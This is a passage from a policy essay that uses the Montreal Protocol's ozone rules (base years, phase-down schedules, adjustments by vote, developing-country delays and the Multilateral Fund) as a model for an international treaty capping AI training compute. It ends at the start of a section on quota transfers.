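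Such a limit would not stop a group from training a smaller model on its own, or from generating attempts for reinforcement learning and sending them out as text. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first, large-scale stage of training, but acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover later training or inference.

The Protocol's treatment of process agents is a better model for inference than its treatment of feedstock. Under a similar rule, a data centre could exclude its inference from the count only if the centre was on an agreed list, had slow external links and accepted inspection. The ozone rule works partly because the list is short and closed to new plants. Companies keep building data centres for inference, so a compute treaty would also need a ceiling on the exempt amount. Its negotiators would then be limiting nearly all the computing that AI chips do.

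## Base years and the lowering of national limits

The formulas for production and consumption only measure what a country did in a year. What it was allowed to do comes from a second calculation:

limit = baseline × percentage for that year

The percentage cut is normally the same for every party in a group, such as the industrialised countries. The baseline is the party's own production or consumption in its base year or years, sometimes with an addition. For the five original CFCs, the consumption baseline is 305,964 ODP-tonnes for the United States and 14,290 for Australia. A 20 percent cut therefore lowered the United States' limit by about 61,000 ODP-tonnes and Australia's by about 2,900.

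### From a freeze to a ban

The 1987 schedule froze CFC consumption, then cut the limit to 80 percent and later 50 percent of the frozen level. Under this schedule, the United States could consume 305,964 ODP-tonnes a year, then 244,771, then 152,982.

The original wording of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* let producing countries exceed their production limits by 10 percent of their 1986 output, and by 15 percent at the last step, to supply developing countries or to let companies concentrate production in fewer plants. A producing country could therefore still have made 65 percent of its 1986 quantity after 1998. The text required only a freeze for halons, from 1992.

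Unusually, the cut to 50 percent would happen by default unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that wanted to stay at 80 percent therefore needed a large majority, and a deadlock would have let the cut go ahead.

The default never took effect because the parties replaced the schedule twice within five years. The table gives the CFC limits for industrialised parties as percentages of 1986 levels.

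| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 80 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

### Tightening by vote

Quick changes to limits are rare in treaty law, where a new obligation normally binds only the states that ratify it. The Protocol has a shortcut for chemicals already on its lists. Under Article 2(9), the parties can change the percentages and dates by a decision called an adjustment. The Secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the parties may vote only if efforts to reach consensus fail. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally enters into force six months after formal notice.

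Adding a new family of chemicals takes an amendment, which each state has to ratify. Ten years after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, 175 of the 198 have ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is a good record for an amendment, but an adjustment would have bound all 198 within months.

In 1987, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The United States and the European Community together used more than half of the world's CFCs, so they could jointly block any adjustment. In 1990 the parties agreed to drop the weighting by consumption. The current text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* still requires two-thirds of the votes, but these must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose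 a cut on the other.

In practice the parties have always adjusted the limits by consensus. In July 2026 they faced a possible vote over a committee seat, which the Ozone Secretariat said would have been the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's history. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that they settled the matter by acclamation. The threat of a vote may still make consensus easier to reach, since a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it.

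### Base years for later chemicals

Each group of chemicals has its own base years, which the Ozone Secretariat lists in its yearly data report. These are the main rules for consumption:

| Chemicals | Industrialised parties | Developing parties |
|---|---|---|
| Original CFCs, halons | 1986 | average of 1995–1997 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | 1989 | average of 1998–2000 |
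| Methyl bromide | 1991 | average of 1995–1998 |
| HCFCs | 1989, plus 2.8% of 1989 CFC consumption | average of 2009–2010 |
| HFCs | average of 2011–2013, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | average of 2020–2022, plus 65% of HCFC baseline |

For the industrialised parties, every base year was over by the time negotiators agreed on it, so nobody could raise a 1986 baseline by making more CFCs. Most of the developing countries' base years were still in the future when the parties chose them, because these countries had later deadlines and expected their use to grow. For the early chemicals, a ceiling per head of population also applied. When a base year is in the future, companies and governments know in advance when extra production could raise a country's later limit.

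The additions for HCFCs and HFCs leave room for substitution. HFCs replaced HCFCs, so a country that still cooled its buildings with HCFCs in 2021 used few HFCs, and a baseline made only of its HFC use would have left it nothing to switch to. The formula in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* therefore gives most developing countries

baseline = (HFCs in 2020 + 2021 + 2022) ÷ 3 + 0.65 × HCFC baseline,

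with everything converted to tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Industrialised countries had mostly finished with HCFCs and got a smaller addition. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan got 25 percent instead of 15.

Ten countries, including India, Pakistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia, may use the average of 2024 to 2026 instead. Their last base year ends on 31 December 2026, so for a few more weeks an extra tonne from their importers and manufacturers still raises the national limit.

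### Factories under construction in 1987

Article 2(6) made an exception to the 1986 baseline for new factories. An industrialised party could add their output to its 1986 production if they were under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day of signature, and national legislation had provided for them before 1 January 1987. The party also had to complete them by the end of 1990, and their output could not raise its consumption above 0.5 kilograms per head.

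The clause names no country, but negotiators wrote it for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 included new CFC plants. The plan was law, which explains the clause's condition about legislation. With about 285 million people, the Soviet Union could have consumed up to roughly 143,000 ODP-tonnes a year under the ceiling, or about 0.5 kilograms per head. That was generous, but less than the roughly 1.3 kilograms per head that the United States used in 1986.

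This concession was relatively narrow. The dates excluded any plant that a government might have ordered in response to the treaty, and the ceiling limited the concession's effect in advance. In return, one of the world's largest CFC producers joined the treaty.

### The race for quota in China

China makes more HFCs than any other country, and its base years of 2020 to 2022 are the best available test of whether producers inflate a baseline. They had a strong incentive. An extra tonne in one of three base years raises the average by a third of a tonne. China's limit is 100 percent of its baseline for five years from 2024, 90 percent for the next six, 70 percent for five and 50 percent for five. By the end of 2044, the extra tonne has therefore earned

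(5 × 1 + 6 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 5.5 tonnes of quota.

The country receives this quota, so a company gains only if its government also divides the quota according to past output. Chinese producers expected theirs to do so. They had operated under HCFC quotas since 2013 and had seen prices rise once supply was short. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) described producers hurrying to finish HFC plants before the base years to compete for more quota. In 2019, the industry added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of HFC-32, 60,000 of HFC-125 and 30,000 of HFC-134a, all common refrigerants.

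A price war followed. A Securities Times investigation, carried by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, found that the main refrigerant makers chased sales from 2020 to 2022 almost regardless of cost. The price of HFC-32 fell sharply, and people in the industry spoke of losing money on every tonne for three years. Weak demand during the pandemic may explain part of the fall in prices, but it doesn't explain three years of selling at a loss, whereas competition for quota does.

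It is harder to say how much this added to China's national baseline. Hu (2024), in *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation*, put production at about 1.6 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2019 and the later production baseline at 1.85 billion. But the HCFC addition may make up as much as a third of that baseline, so average HFC output in the base years could well have been lower than in 2019. The race may mostly have moved quota from one Chinese company to another. China also froze new production capacity for five common HFCs at the start of 2022, two years before the treaty required any freeze but with only a year of the base period left (Inside Climate News, *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*).

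The baseline turned out to be loose. In 2024, the first year of the freeze, China's production was 32 percent below its limit and its consumption 37 percent below. *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already noted that consumption in 2023 was only 85 percent of the baseline, and blamed the formula for leaving too much room to grow. Consumption instead fell, from 769 million tonnes in 2023 to 572 million in 2024. The treaty accounts for little of that fall, since the 2024 limit was 905 million. Unless the parties adjust the schedule, the limit will stay above China's 2024 consumption until 2040, even after it drops to 70 percent of the baseline in 2035.

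### Mali's revised figures

A country can also raise its baseline after the base years end by correcting its data. The parties have had a procedure for this since the early 2000s. The country has to explain why the old figures were wrong and support the new ones with evidence such as customs records or invoices. The Implementation Committee, a small group of parties that handles compliance, then makes a recommendation.

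Mali's request, which was still pending in August 2026, shows how much can depend on old records. All figures are in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

| | Existing data | Proposed data |
|---|---|---|
| HFCs in 2020 | 81,130 | 1,414,693 |
| HFCs in 2021 | 50,780 | 1,079,923 |
| HFCs in 2022 | 106,988 | 1,026,175 |
| Average | 79,633 | 1,173,597 |
| HCFC addition | 320,302 | 320,302 |
| **Limit for 2025** | **399,935** | **1,493,899** |
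| Consumption in 2025 | 1,571,571 | 1,571,571 |
| Excess | 1,171,636 | 77,672 |

On the existing data, Mali used almost four times its limit in 2025. On the proposed data, it would have exceeded its limit by only 5 percent and would need to cut its use by about 14 percent to meet the 2029 step.

Mali's request to revise its baseline deserves suspicion because it would remove 93 percent of the violation, but the old figures look suspicious too. Mali's present limit is about 16 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per person, compared with about 44 in neighbouring Burkina Faso and Niger. The new limit would be about 60 kilograms, half of Guinea's 121. Small importers are easy to miss in a country with long land borders and a new licensing system. The new baseline is also too low to cover Mali's 2025 consumption, and Mali could presumably have chosen a higher one if it were inventing the figures.

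Countries also ask for reductions. Belize asked to lower its 2021 figure from 1,137,903 tonnes to 112,035, apparently to correct a misplaced digit, and the Committee recommended approval. Under the formula, this would lower Belize's limit from 502,263 tonnes to about 163,000, still well above the 63,000 it used in 2025, so the correction would not restrict its current use. Armenia and Somalia asked for increases, and their requests were pending alongside Mali's.

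Some baselines are too low even though the data are right. Averaging over three years protects a country against one bad year, but the pandemic depressed imports in all three. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* recounts that in 2023 the parties took a decision on the pandemic's effect on certain countries' HFC baselines. Under that decision they postponed judgement on Saint Lucia, which used 104,747 tonnes in 2024 against a limit of 83,735. In late 2025, EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 countries with usable data had a latest reported HFC consumption above their baselines.

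### Two base years for compute

A compute treaty would also need a base year, and the choice would matter far more than it did for CFCs. World CFC use grew by a few percent a year in the 1980s, so a freeze in 1989 at 1986 levels required only a modest cut. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If a country's capacity grew at that rate, freezing it at the level of three years earlier would cut it to about a sixteenth.

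Negotiators could avoid this by fixing a world total first and using the base year only to divide it. Suppose that the total is 10²⁹ FLOP of training a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives estimates of each country's share of performance, which lead to these quotas:

| Base date | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | 70%: 7.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 20%: 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 10%: 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
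| March 2025 | 75%: 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 15%: 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 10%: 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

Moving the base date from 2019 to 2025 would cut China's quota by a quarter and barely change that of the United States. China's quota would be largest with a base date at the start of 2022, when its estimated share was about 40 percent. That date would give China 4.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 2.7 times its quota on the 2025 shares. The two countries would have strong reasons to disagree over the 2022 estimate, which is also the weakest. The dataset covered few systems for that year, and the rise in China's share may not have been real.

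The March 2025 shares are already old for this industry. If growth has continued at the same pace, world capacity has increased about fivefold since then, and the new machines may be in different countries from the old ones. The estimates also count each supercomputer in the country where it is located. Many belong to companies with headquarters elsewhere, so a treaty that counted them in the owner's country would produce different quotas from the same data.

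A future base year would invite a race like the one in China, and compute would be easier to inflate than HFCs if the baseline counted operations. A refrigerant maker has to find a buyer for each extra tonne, even at a loss, whereas a data centre can run meaningless calculations for little more than the price of electricity. A baseline of installed chips would be harder to inflate because few companies can make advanced chips, but governments that expected a freeze would still buy chips early.

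The better precedent is the Montreal Protocol's use of 1986 as a base year, because that year was already over when the treaty was agreed. For compute, this would mean reconstructing past holdings from invoices, shipping records and electricity bills, and some countries would claim previously unrecorded data centres, as Mali has done with refrigerants. The wish for a large baseline could help inspectors, because a government would get quota only for the chips it declares and so would have a reason not to hide them. It might also declare chips that don't exist, so inspectors would have to see the hardware.

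Data centres under construction would need their own version of Article 2(6). Companies announce projects years before they install any chips, and each government would want to include all of its own in its baseline. The 1987 conditions carry over fairly well. A treaty could accept only projects whose building and chip contracts were both signed before a date already past, require completion by a deadline, and cap the total that any country could add.

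### Algorithmic progress against a fixed limit

Suppose the base year is settled. The percentages would then have to contend with algorithmic progress, which Barnett's source put at a factor of about three a year. If B is the budget as a fraction of its starting value and t is the number of years since then, the budget supports capabilities that would have needed

B × 3ᵗ

times the starting compute at the outset. To keep this figure at 1, the parties would have to cut the budget to a third of its previous level every year. The table shows what the Protocol's 1987 schedule would have done instead.

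| Years after the freeze | Limit in the 1987 schedule | Equivalent starting compute | Limit needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 65 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 50% | 9,842 | 0.005% |

The last row is only illustrative, because its rate of three comes from years in which researchers had more compute every year. A budget might lower that rate, though Barnett's work suggests that many useful experiments would fit within one. Even at a rate of two, the 1987 schedule would let the equivalent compute grow about 13-fold in four years and 256-fold in nine.

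Fixed limits on single runs have the same problem. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to be more capable, potentially much more so, by the time any agreement takes effect. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months.

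A schedule that held AI capabilities constant would cut training compute by almost 99 percent in four years, which is effectively a phase-out. Industrialised countries phased out CFCs nearly as fast, but by then their chemical companies had other refrigerants to sell. A budget that fell more slowly would delay the growth of capabilities without stopping it, and governments should be clear about whether they are agreeing to a delay or a halt.

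Adjustments by vote would be too slow on their own. An ordinary adjustment requires six months' notice before the meeting and takes effect six months after it, so it takes at least a year, in which the equivalent compute would triple. The treaty would have to include the cuts from the start and reserve adjustments for changes in the rate. The 1987 default would suit these cuts well, because each would happen on its date unless a large majority stopped it.

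The 1987 voting formula required adjustments to have the support of parties with half of total consumption. If a compute treaty used the same rule, the United States could block any adjustment alone, because it has 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance. The 1990 formula would remove that veto, but the United States would be unlikely to join a treaty in which others could lower its limit without its consent.

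### The American country caps

One government, the United States, has written national compute allocations into law, though only for other countries. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced American AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland, could buy them up to a cap.

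Each country's cap for the three years from 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, and an H100 scores about 15,840. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count towards the cap, and approved data-centre companies had separate allowances.

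The rule had no base year. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Iceland, with 400,000. Countries therefore had no baseline to inflate and no old data to dispute, but the caps bore no relation to what a country already had or needed. The caps also covered only new imports. Running at 40 percent of full speed, 50,000 H100s would add about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year to what a country's existing chips could do.

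The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

A replacement reached the draft stage, and Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reconstructs its contents from press reports of 5 March 2026. The draft dropped the national totals and set tiers by purchase size. Orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had a limited exemption from licensing, and larger projects would have needed prior approval. If one buyer wanted more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in American AI.

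These tiers would also have applied to allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent the spread of the technology, but objected that such broad requirements looked like bargaining leverage over allies. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position. On 13 March, eight days after the first reports, the government listed the draft as withdrawn.

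## Extra time and money for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol based its terms for developing countries on how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals each used per person, whereas the American rule would have given India and Iceland the same cap. Developing countries that used little got later deadlines, a later baseline and eventually money to help them stop using the chemicals.

### Who qualified

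Article 5 of the 1987 treaty, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, lets a developing country delay meeting each limit by ten years if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person a year. Countries with this right are called Article 5 parties.

To qualify, a country had to be under the threshold when the treaty took effect for it, or at some later time before a cut-off that the parties eventually set at 1 January 1999. The article has no provision for withdrawing the status from a country that becomes rich. *The Ozone Depleting Substances (Regulation and Control) Rules, 2000* (2000), from India's Ministry of Environment and Forests, lists South Korea, Singapore, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates alongside Chad and Mali. The first four still have the status today.

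During the delay, an Article 5 party could not consume more than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person in any year, or more than 0.2 kilograms per person of the chemicals that the parties added in 1990. The 0.3-kilogram limit also capped the party's baseline, which first applied with the freeze of July 1999.

The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person was very loose for the largest countries, and poverty restrained consumption far more than the treaty did. China had about 1.23 billion people in 1997, so it could have consumed 369,000 ODP-tonnes, more than the American baseline for CFCs. It consumed about 87,600, according to the World Bank (2014). The Indian government said in edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs* that India's use did not exceed 20 grams per person between 1995 and 1997. If each of the roughly 4.5 billion people in developing countries had used 0.3 kilograms,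 the total would have exceeded the world's CFC output of the late 1980s.

The ten-year gap also grew to fourteen years for the final ban on CFCs. The current text from the Ozone Secretariat ties the delay for developing countries to the dates agreed in London in 1990, so they kept their 2010 deadline when industrialised countries moved theirs forward to 1996.

### Supplies during the delay

Most developing countries had no CFC factories. If the industrialised producers had simply cut their output on schedule, countries with a legal right to keep using CFCs might have had nobody to buy them from.

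The treaty let industrialised producers make 10 to 15 percent more than their limits, mainly to supply developing countries' "basic domestic needs". Consumption limits didn't need a matching margin, because exports to other parties are subtracted from consumption. A country that made 100,000 ODP-tonnes in 1986 could consume nothing after its own phase-out in 1996, but could still make up to 15,000 ODP-tonnes a year for developing countries. An Article 5 party that could not find enough supplies before its own limits began could also bring the problem to the next Meeting of the Parties.

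The allowances were a fixed percentage of 1986 output, which had no particular connection with what the buyers needed. In 1998, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, the parties asked their technical panel to estimate the amount of CFCs developing countries would need from 1999 to 2010, and how much of this the industrialised countries should make. The next year they agreed to phase out the allowances, the environmental news site edie reported. The new limits for CFCs were percentages of what each producer had made for developing countries in 1995 to 1997. They fell to 80 percent in 2003, 50 percent in 2005, 15 percent in 2007 and zero in 2010, when the buyers' right to consume CFCs also ended.

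That correction was sensible but late. An open-ended allowance would have kept open factories whose only customers were about to leave the market, and it would have given the owners a reason to hope those customers would stay.

### Growth in China and India, then closure

China used the delay to produce and consume more ozone-depleting substances. Its consumption rose by more than 12 percent a year from 1986 to 1997, a total increase of about 3.5-fold, and it became the world's largest producer and consumer. The World Bank also notes that making these chemicals was becoming more profitable, while the alternatives were uncompetitive.

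Even so, the developing countries' total consumption stayed fairly small, so the harm to the ozone layer was real but bearable. Figures in the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) imply that all Article 5 parties together consumed about 211,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1997. At that rate, they would consume 2.1 million ODP-tonnes in ten years, roughly what the world's CFC factories produced every two years in the late 1980s.

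Growth then stopped, and China announced that it had met the July 1999 freeze with the help of donors, according to UNEP's *Report of the 11th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The World Bank's project results page, *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, puts Chinese CFC production at 50,351 ODP-tonnes in 1997. On 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline, China closed its last six CFC plants, keeping only exempted production. Some Chinese companies later made CFC-11 illegally. India made no more than 22,588 tonnes of CFCs in 1999 and ended general production in August 2008, also ahead of the deadline.

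India's path shows how a domestic schedule can fill the gaps in a treaty. The Protocol gave Article 5 parties long flat stretches between cuts. India's rules set a lower production ceiling every year:

| Year | Treaty limit on CFC consumption, share of baseline | India's production ceiling (tonnes) | Share of 1999 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100% | 20,706 | 92% |
| 2003 | 100% | 15,058 | 67% |
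| 2005 | 50% | 11,294 | 50% |
| 2006 | 50% | 7,342 | 33% |
| 2007 | 15% | 3,389 | 15% |
| 2009 | 15% | 1,130 | 5% |
| 2010 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With yearly ceilings, an inspector could see that India was falling behind in 2001, four years before the treaty's first cut. India accepted these ceilings because a fund was paying the cost of meeting them.

### Paying for the switch

The 1987 treaty had only a general promise to "facilitate" aid, credits and subsidies. In London in 1990, the parties replaced it with the Multilateral Fund, paid for by industrialised countries. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–13 July 2000* (2000), the Fund covers the incremental costs of complying and gets new money every three years.

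An incremental cost is the extra cost of doing something without the controlled substance. If a company has to buy new machinery to make refrigerators without CFCs, the Fund can pay for the change, but it won't pay for a factory that the company would have needed anyway. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) gives detailed rules for HCFCs. To cover higher running costs, air-conditioner makers could get $6.30 for each kilogram of HCFC given up, and foam makers $1.60 for one common type. Companies got nothing for converting equipment installed after 21 September 2007, which removed the incentive to build a production line just to be paid to convert it.

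An executive committee of seven donor and seven recipient countries decides what to fund. It tries for consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs the same double majority as an adjustment to the limits, so neither group can set terms or award money without support from the other. In 1999 China and India belonged to the six-country subgroup that worked out the contracts for closing their own CFC factories. This looks like a conflict of interest, but it also made it hard for either government to complain later that rich countries had imposed the terms.

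At first the Fund paid company by company. In China this was slow and expensive, and it gave the government no control over the national total, because one company could expand while another converted. From 1997 a new project dealt with whole industries. Chinese companies bid each year for contracts to give up ozone-depleting substances, and those that asked for the least money per kilogram won. The project eventually covered ten sectors and received $440 million in grants.

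The closure contracts were part of the same shift:

| Contract | Maximum payment | What the country had to do |
|---|---|---|
| China, CFCs (1999) | $150 million over 10 years | cut production in stages and close all CFC plants |
| India, CFCs (1999) | $82 million over 10 years | close all CFC plants, and eventually its HCFC plants |
| China, HCFCs (2013) | $380 million | end HCFC production for controlled uses by 2030 |

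The CFC contracts cost about $3 per kilogram of yearly output in China and $3.60 in India. The 2013 contract, announced in UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013), also required China to retire idle plants. This was wise, because owners can restart an idle plant when prices rise.

The Fund paid in instalments, and recipient countries had to change their laws as well as their output. India's rules banned new CFC production capacity and made the contract's ceilings binding on any company that took the money. Companies that the Fund paid to convert also had to declare that they had destroyed, dismantled or disabled their old equipment.

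By 2010 the committee had a standard contract for HCFCs. A country got its next instalment only after it had met its limits and, in most larger cases, an independent organisation had verified the figures. If the country exceeded a limit, the committee could deduct a fixed sum for every ODP-tonne over it, and resume payments once the country had caught up.

It is hard to know how much of the phase-out was due to the money, because substitutes were improving and some plants would have closed anyway. But few governments shut profitable factories two and a half years early without being paid to, and China itself credited the Fund. By November 1999, donors still owed $124 million of the $983 million they had pledged for 1991 to 1998, or about 13 percent.

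### Separate timetables under Kigali

When the parties added HFCs to the Protocol in 2016, they divided the developing countries into two groups. India and nine other countries got later base years and later cuts.

| | Most industrialised parties | First Article 5 group, including China | Second Article 5 group, including India |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC base years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
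| Freeze | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Intermediate cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

India's schedule leaves most of the reduction to the end. Its limit will still be 70 percent of the baseline in 2046 and will drop to 15 percent in 2047.

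China's size as an HFC producer helps explain why it accepted earlier dates. Down To Earth's *A win-win deal* put China's share of world HFC production at 60 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for India. The parties thus stopped treating all developing countries alike, although China remained an Article 5 party and kept its access to the Fund. The Ozone Secretariat reports that HFC production and consumption in Article 5 parties began to fall in 2023, a year before the first group's freeze.

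### The 2026 budget and the funding clause

In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027 to 2029. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier budgets. The total is 28 percent below the $965 million for 2024 to 2026, which Kaur called a record in *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund*. In July the Ozone Secretariat told delegates that the Protocol's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion.

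The cut may do less harm than those figures suggest. The Fund has $335 million left over, so it has evidently had trouble spending its money, and more pledges would not have solved that. But if the panel is even roughly right, some countries will ask for help that the Fund cannot give.

Article 5(5) states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" effective financial help and transfers of technology. If a country has taken all practicable steps and still can't meet a limit because the help was inadequate, it may notify the Secretariat in writing under Article 5(6). The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting. Article 5(7) suspends the non-compliance procedure against that country until that meeting, or for longer if the parties agree.

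The parties decide each case under the clause by the same double majority that the Fund uses, so a country has no right to ignore the limits, and the donors could refuse to accept its excuse. The clause still gives donors a reason to pay, because underfunding weakens their case against any country that misses a target. It also invites disputes over why a target was missed, because a government can nearly always find some delayed project to blame.

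### A late start for compute

Latecomers would make a similar complaint about a compute treaty, but for a different reason. Developing countries could fairly say that industrialised countries had caused the ozone problem, because they had released most of the CFCs already in the air. Nobody can point to comparable past damage from AI training, so the latecomers' case would be about opportunity. A quota based on past use would turn a temporary American lead into a legal entitlement, and countries with no large data centres would get almost nothing.

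That complaint deserves a response, but a ten-year delay would be a poor one because AI computing power grows much faster than the use of ozone-depleting substances did. China's consumption of those substances took eleven years to grow 3.5-fold. The computing power of leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months, so it grows by the same factor in about 16 months. Algorithmic progress would add to that growth.

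Small users are also harder to ignore under a compute budget. A country of 10 million people could not have damaged the ozone layer much with its CFCs. But if the world training budget is again 10²⁹ FLOP a year, with a tenth of it for all countries other than the United States and China, a country of that size with an average share per person would get about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a trivial part of the world total, but it is enough for fifteen training runs at the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, or five the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

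The risk of exempting latecomers depends on what the budget is for. If the aim is to slow the growth of AI as a whole, exempting most of them for a short time is tolerable, because if they all doubled their compute, the world total would rise by only 10 percent. If the aim is to prevent any single dangerous run, someone could carry out that run in a country exempt from every limit. A treaty could serve both aims by applying a per-run threshold to everyone from the first day and delaying only the latecomers' national budgets.

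Because companies can rent chips across borders, exempt countries would also attract foreign developers. Any delay for developing countries would have to exclude computing done for foreign customers, which would count toward the budgets of the customers' home countries instead.

### China as a latecomer

China makes the per-head test unworkable for compute. If quotas followed the March 2025 shares of supercomputer performance, they would come to about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per American, about 20 times the 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per Chinese citizen. China would then easily count as a developing country by the Protocol's 1987 reasoning.

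The Montreal Protocol's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head was a little under a quarter of American CFC use per head. If the compute treaty also set a ceiling at that fraction of American compute per head, China, with 1.41 billion people, could grow from 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to about 7.2 × 10²⁸, almost the whole American quota. China would catch up in 21 months if its capacity doubled every nine months and American capacity stayed the same. Export controls and a shortage of advanced chips might prevent growth that fast, but it is hard to imagine an American government signing a treaty that allowed it.

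The parties to the Protocol could offer China generous terms because CFCs gave no country power over another. If China had doubled its output of refrigerators, American security would not have suffered. But the American and Chinese governments both see advanced AI as a source of military and economic strength, and each would judge any extra time given to the other by what the other might do with it.

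The Kigali Amendment is a better model. It kept China's formal status as a developing country but gave it earlier deadlines than India. A compute treaty could likewise group countries by their total computing capacity, with the United States and China together in the group that must act first. China could still claim a larger share of the world budget because of its population, but a larger quota need not come with extra years of unrestricted growth.

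### Alternatives to a delay

A guaranteed minimum allowance would treat smaller latecomers more fairly than a base year. Negotiators could reserve, say, 5 percent of the 10²⁹ FLOP and divide it equally among 150 countries. Each would get about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, the output of roughly 2,700 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed. But most of these countries don't own that many. At 2025 prices the chips alone would cost over $80 million, not counting the building and electricity. India's experience with CFCs is a warning, since a legal right to 300 grams per person did little for a country that used 20.

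Donors could pay for developing countries to use data centres abroad. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, recommended a global fund for AI that would, among other things, provide shared computing for countries that cannot afford their own. Donors could contribute computing time as well as money. If the work ran in data centres that inspectors already visited, it would add little to the work of verification. But recipients would depend on the host, which could cut off access during a quarrel. A treaty would therefore need something like the Protocol's promise of supplies, and preferably several hosts in rival countries.

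Sharing the benefits goes further by giving latecomers the products of training without requiring them to train models themselves. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1 percent of world economic output. A treaty could also require cheap access to finished models. This comes closest to the work of the Multilateral Fund, which helped countries obtain refrigeration without CFCs. Access to a good model may be enough for a health ministry that wants a diagnostic tool, but it would not satisfy a government that wants AI for its armed forces, or one that doesn't trust a foreign company to keep the service running.

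The closure contracts would be the hardest part to copy. Buying out 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of a stock of 10 million, would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, more than four times the Fund's budget for the next three years. The price of the chips is also only a small part of what their owner would give up. The Fund could calculate an incremental cost because a refrigerator without CFCs does the same job as one with them. A large training run has no comparable substitute, so its owner would ask for the value of the model it might have produced, which nobody knows how to estimate.

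The most useful payments would probably buy access and inspection. Article 5(5) to (7) makes compliance depend on payment, and negotiators should be careful about copying that. If a late payment lets a country exceed its CFC limit for a year, the damage is small and the country can make up for it with deeper cuts. But a model trained during a funding dispute will still exist after the donors pay. A late payment might reasonably excuse a country from a reporting deadline or a minor cut in its budget, but not from the limit on individual training runs.

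## Transferring quotas between countries and dividing them among companies

The Multilateral Fund paid developing countries to close their CFC factories permanently. Industrialised countries got no such payments, but as their limits fell, the Protocol let them save money by closing a factory, transferring their production limit to another country and buying the chemical there. Each government also had to decide which of its companies could use the national limit and whether they could sell their shares of it.

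### How a production transfer works

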